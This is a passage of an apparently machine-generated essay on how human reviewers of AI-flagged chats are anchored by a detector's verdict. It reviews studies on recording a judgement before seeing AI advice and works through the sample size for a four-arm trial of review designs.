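| AI flags the radiologist agreed with | 71% | 65% |
| Accuracy when the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |
| Images on which the AI seemed useful | 36% | 17% |

The accuracy figures cover only the findings on which radiologists usually agree, where the correct answers are most reliable.

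The best evidence of anchoring comes from findings close to the 60% threshold. An X-ray with a likelihood of 58% should look much like one with a likelihood of 62%, but only the second had a triangle. Radiologists who saw the AI's output from the start reported 20% of the findings just below the threshold and 48% of those just above it. For those who judged first, the figures were 25% and 40%. The triangle itself therefore seems to have influenced radiologists, but about half as strongly when they had already committed to an answer.

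The difference between the two groups came mostly from minor findings. When the AI flagged something critical to the animal's health, 67% of the radiologists' decisions agreed with it in one group and 65% in the other. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that people put more effort into serious findings. If that is right, reviewers may be less easily anchored when they judge a death threat than when they judge a mild insult. However, the researchers chose this analysis only after seeing their results.

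With so few radiologists, the other differences are uncertain too. The six-point gap in agreement was significant only because the study used a lenient threshold of 10% and a one-sided test. Both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image, but individual speeds varied so much that the experiment could have missed a difference of more than a minute. The similar averages therefore don't show that judging first takes no extra time, though people often read them that way.

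In the table, judging first lowered accuracy by two points when the AI was right and raised it by four when the AI was wrong. If those differences were real, they would cancel out for an AI that was right two-thirds of the time, and judging first would help with any less accurate AI. Neither difference is much larger than its standard error, so the two-thirds figure is only an illustration. Still, by this reasoning, judging first is more likely to help in a queue where most flags are false.

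### Is it the commitment or the pause?

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared several ways of making people think before they accept an AI's suggestion. In the study, 199 online participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time and explained its suggested replacements in terms of carbohydrate content and flavour.

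Some participants saw the suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to decide first, wait 30 seconds or click a button to see them. Buçinca and colleagues call these last three designs cognitive forcing functions and report their results together:

| When the AI picked the wrong ingredient | No AI | AI shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI | – | 64% | 48% |
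| Picked the right ingredient | 49% | 8% | 27% |

The forcing designs clearly reduced over-reliance, but people who used them still did much worse on these meals than people who had no AI.

Across all the meals, participants picked the right ingredient 57% of the time with the forcing designs and 56% without them. Since a quarter of the AI's suggestions were wrong, these averages imply that the forcing designs lowered accuracy from about 72% to 67% when the AI was right. People had become more sceptical of the AI's correct suggestions as well as its wrong ones.

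The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment is good evidence for interrupting people in some way, but it does not show that recording a judgement works better than a 30-second delay. A delay would be simpler to introduce, but it would leave no record of what the reviewer thought before seeing the explanation.

The newest test seems more favourable to judging first. In *Thinking Twice*, Hussein Keke, Eisenhardt and Meske (2026) gave 130 people two well-known puzzles that tempt most people into a wrong answer. People without help solved 33% of them, those who could consult ChatGPT from the start solved 49%, and those who could first try alone solved 67%.

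But ChatGPT's answers were always correct, so the experiment could not test whether trying first protects people from bad advice. People did ask for help more often when they could try first. Those 39 people used 52 prompts, while the 41 who had ChatGPT from the start used 26. Perhaps attempting a puzzle showed them how hard it was. Reviewers couldn't choose whether to ask for help if the explanation appeared automatically.

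*AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a less encouraging result from a task closer to threat review. In a study of 373 people making decisions about psychiatric patients' risk of violence, three forcing interventions failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations.

### First answers that stick

The radiologists who judged first rarely changed their minds, revising only 70 of 10,560 provisional diagnoses. Those 70 were about 5% of the diagnoses that conflicted with the AI's. Because the AI was more accurate than they were, they missed many chances to correct mistakes.

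Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, found the same reluctance in ten datasets from tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and detecting deepfakes. When the AI correctly contradicted people's first answer, they switched only 34% of the time. When the AI was wrong and their first answer was right, they kept it 80% of the time.

The advice correctly contradicted people's first judgment in 21 of every 100 cases, and incorrectly in 13. People therefore corrected about seven mistakes per 100 cases and introduced between two and three. The advice helped, but people left about 14 mistakes that they could have corrected by following it. In a review queue, some of these mistakes would be real threats that a reviewer dismissed at first and refused to reconsider.

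Berger and colleagues propose that one person and the AI judge each case independently, without advice, and that a second person break the tie if they disagree. When they simulated this rule with the existing decisions, it was about 4.5 percentage points more accurate than giving people advice. It needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset.

The rule would suit flagged prompts badly, because the detector's verdict already counts as a vote for a violation on every one. Suppose a reviewer working without that verdict upholds 20% of false flags. Of the 80% the first reviewer dismisses, a second reviewer would uphold 20%, or 16% of the total. The company would then uphold 36% of false flags instead of 20%. In Berger and colleagues' data, too, the rule was about 12 percentage points less accurate than advice when the AI was wrong. It did better overall because the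 AI was right 77% of the time.

A company that worried more about false accusations could require two independent reviewers to agree before it upheld a flag. If each reviewer wrongly upheld 20% of false flags and their errors were unrelated, both would uphold only 4%. The company would also miss more violations, because two reviewers who each catch 95% would both uphold only about 90%. In practice, the same ambiguous prompts would probably mislead both reviewers, so requiring agreement would prevent fewer false accusations, and miss fewer additional violations, than in this calculation.

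### First answers that give way

In other experiments, people readily changed their minds after recording a first judgment. The investigators who saw autopsy photographs before hearing a story about the death usually ended up following the story. *Bias is persistent* (Oberlader and Verschuere, 2025) tested the ordering principle behind LSU-E more directly, with 308 people, most of them new to the task.

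Participants used a short checklist to score the risk that a man convicted of rape would reoffend. The correct score was below average. They then decided how closely their own assessment should follow it. Some also received irrelevant details that made the man seem dangerous, such as his lack of empathy for the victim:

| Irrelevant details | People who departed from the score |
|---|---|
| Never given | 48% |
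| Given before the scoring | 76% |
| Given after the scoring | 72% |

Nearly all the departures were upwards. Never seeing the details protected people, but scoring the case before seeing them gave almost no protection. The data were about 7.5 times as likely if the order had no effect as if it had the predicted benefit. Among people who completed the checklist correctly, this ratio fell to 2.75, which is only weak evidence that the order had no effect.

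The experiment left out an important part of LSU because it didn't limit how far participants could depart from the score. They had to justify their assessment, but this didn't restrain them much. In the group that scored the case first, 53 of 103 people cited the irrelevant details as their reason for going higher. A review process that requires a reason therefore also needs a rule about which reasons are acceptable.

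It isn't clear why people keep their first answer in some experiments and change it in others. One plausible explanation is that the radiologists received only a second opinion on an X-ray they had already studied, while the people in the other two experiments learned new and vivid facts. A detector's explanation can provide a second opinion or new facts. Reviewers who have judged first may keep their judgment if they see only the detector's verdict, but change it if the explanation quotes a message they had overlooked.

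A trial with doctors fits this idea. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues asked 70 American doctors to diagnose written cases with a version of GPT-4 that explained its suggestions and compared them with the doctor's. Doctors who had answered first were willing to revise after seeing the AI's analysis, and their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

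Even so, answering first brought no advantage. Doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85% overall and those who answered first scored 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. On the diagnosis and next steps alone, doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored about nine points higher. The AI by itself scored higher than unaided doctors, so relying on it was usually sensible. Answering first took 57 seconds (about 9%) longer per case, though this difference could also be due to chance.

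In the trial, the AI also appeared to anchor on the doctors' answers, sometimes despite instructions to ignore them. Doctors who answered first pasted their answers into the system along with the case. In a sample of these cases, all three of the doctor's diagnoses appeared in the AI's own list 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI answered first. A company should therefore generate a detector's explanation without giving the model the reviewer's verdict, or the explanation may repeat it.

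### One ambiguous prompt, reviewed in order

This invented chat shows how an LSU-style review could work. A man writes that he looks after his father, who has dementia. He complains that his brother never visits and adds, "I can't keep doing this." Several messages later, he asks how many of his father's sleeping tablets would kill someone. He then says that the box is half empty and asks whether he should call an ambulance.

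The detector labels the chat as planned violence with high confidence. According to its explanation, the user asks for a fatal amount of a relative's medicine, has expressed distress about caring for him, and does not seek medical help.

| Step | What the reviewer sees | What the reviewer records |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The whole chat, with no score, label or explanation | No violation; fairly confident; deciding passage: the half-empty box and the question about an ambulance |
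| 2 | The label "planned violence" | No change |
| 3 | The explanation | First claim true and already considered; second true but overlooked; third false |
| 4 | The chat again | Changed to "needs a more detailed review"; less confident; reason: "I can't keep doing this" |

In the first step, the reviewer may look up slang or the company's policy, since both help them understand the chat. The deciding passage shows what the judgement is based on, so if the reviewer later changes the decision, a colleague can check whether the explanation revealed something new or only made the same passage look worse.

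Showing the label separately from the explanation adds a click, but lets the company see which one changes reviewers' minds. In this case, the label had no effect. The explanation contained one useful point and one error, and the reviewer could find both by returning to the chat.

The revision may or may not be right. An exhausted carer is more likely to need help than to be planning a murder, and a second look could establish which. But the reviewer based the revision on a sentence the user wrote. If the company wants an independent check, it should not accept "The detector was highly confident" as a reason. If a reviewer reversed a judgement they had marked as certain, the company could ask for a second opinion from someone who had not read the explanation, in line with the LSU confidence rule.

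Recording the first judgement also makes the detector's influence visible. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) collected people's choices before showing them an AI's recommendation for this reason. In the log above, only the entry from the first step is independent of the detector, so a company measuring how often its reviewers and detector agree should use that entry rather than the final decision.

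The wording of the explanation will affect how well the third step works. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies, with a total of 731 participants, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking them took less effort than solving the task. A reviewer could check an explanation in seconds if it linked each claim to a message, but would have to reread the whole chat to check a claim like "the user's tone suggests intent."

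The main drawback is that the reviewer can't use the explanation to save reading time. Suppose a full reading takes five minutes and the extra steps take one. A reviewer could then complete 75 reviews in a 7.5-hour day, compared with 150 if explanations cut each review to three minutes. A company could limit the full procedure to the 20% of flags with the most serious consequences, such as those that might lead to a police report. Reviews would then average 3.6 minutes, allowing 125 a day.

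Strict quotas would undermine the procedure by rushing reviewers. In the experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, pathologists gave the AI's estimate more weight when they had limited time, even though they had judged the same images alone two weeks before. A reviewer in a hurry could also click "no violation" without much thought, wait for the explanation and then make the real decision. Very short first readings or many reversals by the same reviewer would be signs of this.

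### The queue itself reveals a flag

Even with the label hidden, a reviewer whose queue contains only flagged chats knows that the detector flagged each one. If 80 of every 100 flags are right, the reviewer can assume before reading a chat that it has an 80% chance of being a violation.

Mixing in chats that the detector did not flag would weaken this assumption. Adding 25 harmless, unflagged chats for every 100 flagged ones would lower the share of violations to 64% (80 of 125). Adding 100 would lower it to 40%, but reviewers would have twice as many chats to read. Mixing would achieve much less where most flags are false. If only 8% of flags are right, reviewers already have little reason to assume that a chat in the queue breaks a rule.

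The added chats have to resemble the flagged ones, because a reviewer would immediately recognise a request for a soup recipe as filler. Better choices would be chats about medicines, weapons or violent fiction that the detector scored just below its threshold. Reviewing these would also reveal some of the violations the detector misses.

Adding unflagged chats to the queue would intrude on users' privacy, because employees would read personal conversations that nothing had marked as dangerous. A company could reduce this intrusion by using invented chats or chats that users had agreed to share, provided reviewers could not easily recognise them. It should tell reviewers that the queue is mixed, but not which chats are which. It would also have to keep urgent cases out of the mixed queue, since a possible attack can't wait while reviewers read unflagged chats.

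### A trial with four arms

A trial could find out whether the procedure helps by assigning reviewers at random to four arms:

| Arm | What the reviewer sees |
|---|---|
| No explanation | The chat alone |
| Verdict only | The detector's label, with the chat |
| Explanation first | The label and written explanation, then the chat |
| Explanation after | The chat; then, after a recorded judgement, the label and explanation |

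All four arms would use the same mixed queue, so that reviewers in the first arm, and in the opening step of the fourth, would not know whether a prompt had been flagged. Comparing the second arm with the first would show the effect of the verdict, comparing the third with the second would show what the explanation adds, and comparing the fourth with the third would show whether judging first helps.

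*More Isn't Always Better* (2026) provides a model for the fourth arm. Its participants made a prediction and rated their confidence from 1 to 7, then saw an AI's prediction with an explanation in ordinary language. They had to select the features the AI had highlighted, to show that they had read the explanation, before making a final prediction and rating their confidence again. Reviewers in the third arm should complete the same reading check. Otherwise, the fourth arm might do better only because its reviewers read the explanation more carefully.

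Reviewers in every arm should also record their confidence and the deciding passage when they make their final decision, so that the fourth arm isn't the only one where people write these down. People in the fourth arm would still think about each chat twice. Given the result that a 30-second wait worked about as well as deciding first, a company might want to add a fifth arm with a simple delay.

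The main outcome would be the share of false flags that reviewers uphold. The trial also needs real violations, because a reviewer who dismissed everything would uphold no false flags. With both kinds of chat, the researchers could calculate sensitivity and the criterion for each arm. As in the used-car experiment, independent experts would decide the correct answers. Closed cases would be the safest material, because nobody's account would depend on which arm a reviewer was in.

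Suppose that reviewers uphold 20% of false flags with the verdict only, and that the trial should be able to detect a rise to 30% when they read the explanation first. The usual standard is an 80% chance of detecting a real effect (the power) and a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. The corresponding values from the normal curve are 0.84 and 1.96. The number of decisions on false flags needed in each arm is:

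n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.30 × 0.70) / (0.30 − 0.20)²

n = 7.84 × 0.37 / 0.01 ≈ 290

This assumes that every decision is independent. But each reviewer would make many decisions, and a strict reviewer tends to be strict throughout. The intraclass correlation measures how alike one person's decisions are, from 0 (no more alike than decisions by different people) to 1 (identical). If it is 0.05 and each reviewer judges 20 false flags, the number has to grow by a factor known as the design effect:

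design effect = 1 + (20 − 1) × 0.05 = 1.95

290 × 1.95 ≈ 570

Each arm would need 29 reviewers, or 116 in total. If a fifth of the flagged chats were false flags, each reviewer would have to judge 100 flagged chats as well as the unflagged ones. At six minutes each, the flagged chats alone would take ten hours.

Many companies can't spare 116 reviewers. The Snapchat experiment needed only 25 moderators because each worked with every display, which cancels out differences between strict and lenient people. But someone who has read a hundred explanations has learned what the detector looks for, and may use that knowledge in the arm without explanations. Rotating the order of the arms would help the researchers detect this but not prevent it.

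The chats need to vary as well. If all 116 reviewers judged the same 20 false flags, a few unusually persuasive explanations could decide the result, which was also a weakness at MIT Solve. The calculation above doesn't account for this problem. Giving each reviewer a different selection from a bank of several hundred false flags would largely solve it.

A trial of this size could still miss the benefit of judging first. Among the veterinary radiologists, judging first lowered agreement with the AI's flags by six percentage points. If it lowered the share of false flags upheld by the same amount, from 30% to 24%, the trial would need about 855 decisions per arm to detect this, or about 1,670 after allowing for similarity between decisions by the same reviewer. That is 84 reviewers in each of the two arms that test the order. A company with fewer reviewers could drop the other two arms or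 pool its results with those of other companies.

If reviewers in the fourth arm upheld fewer false flags but just as many real violations, judging first would have made them more discerning. If they upheld fewer of both, they might just be sticking to their first answers. The researchers could check this directly by using the log to count how often reviewers moved from a wrong judgement to a right one after reading the explanation, and how often they moved the other way.
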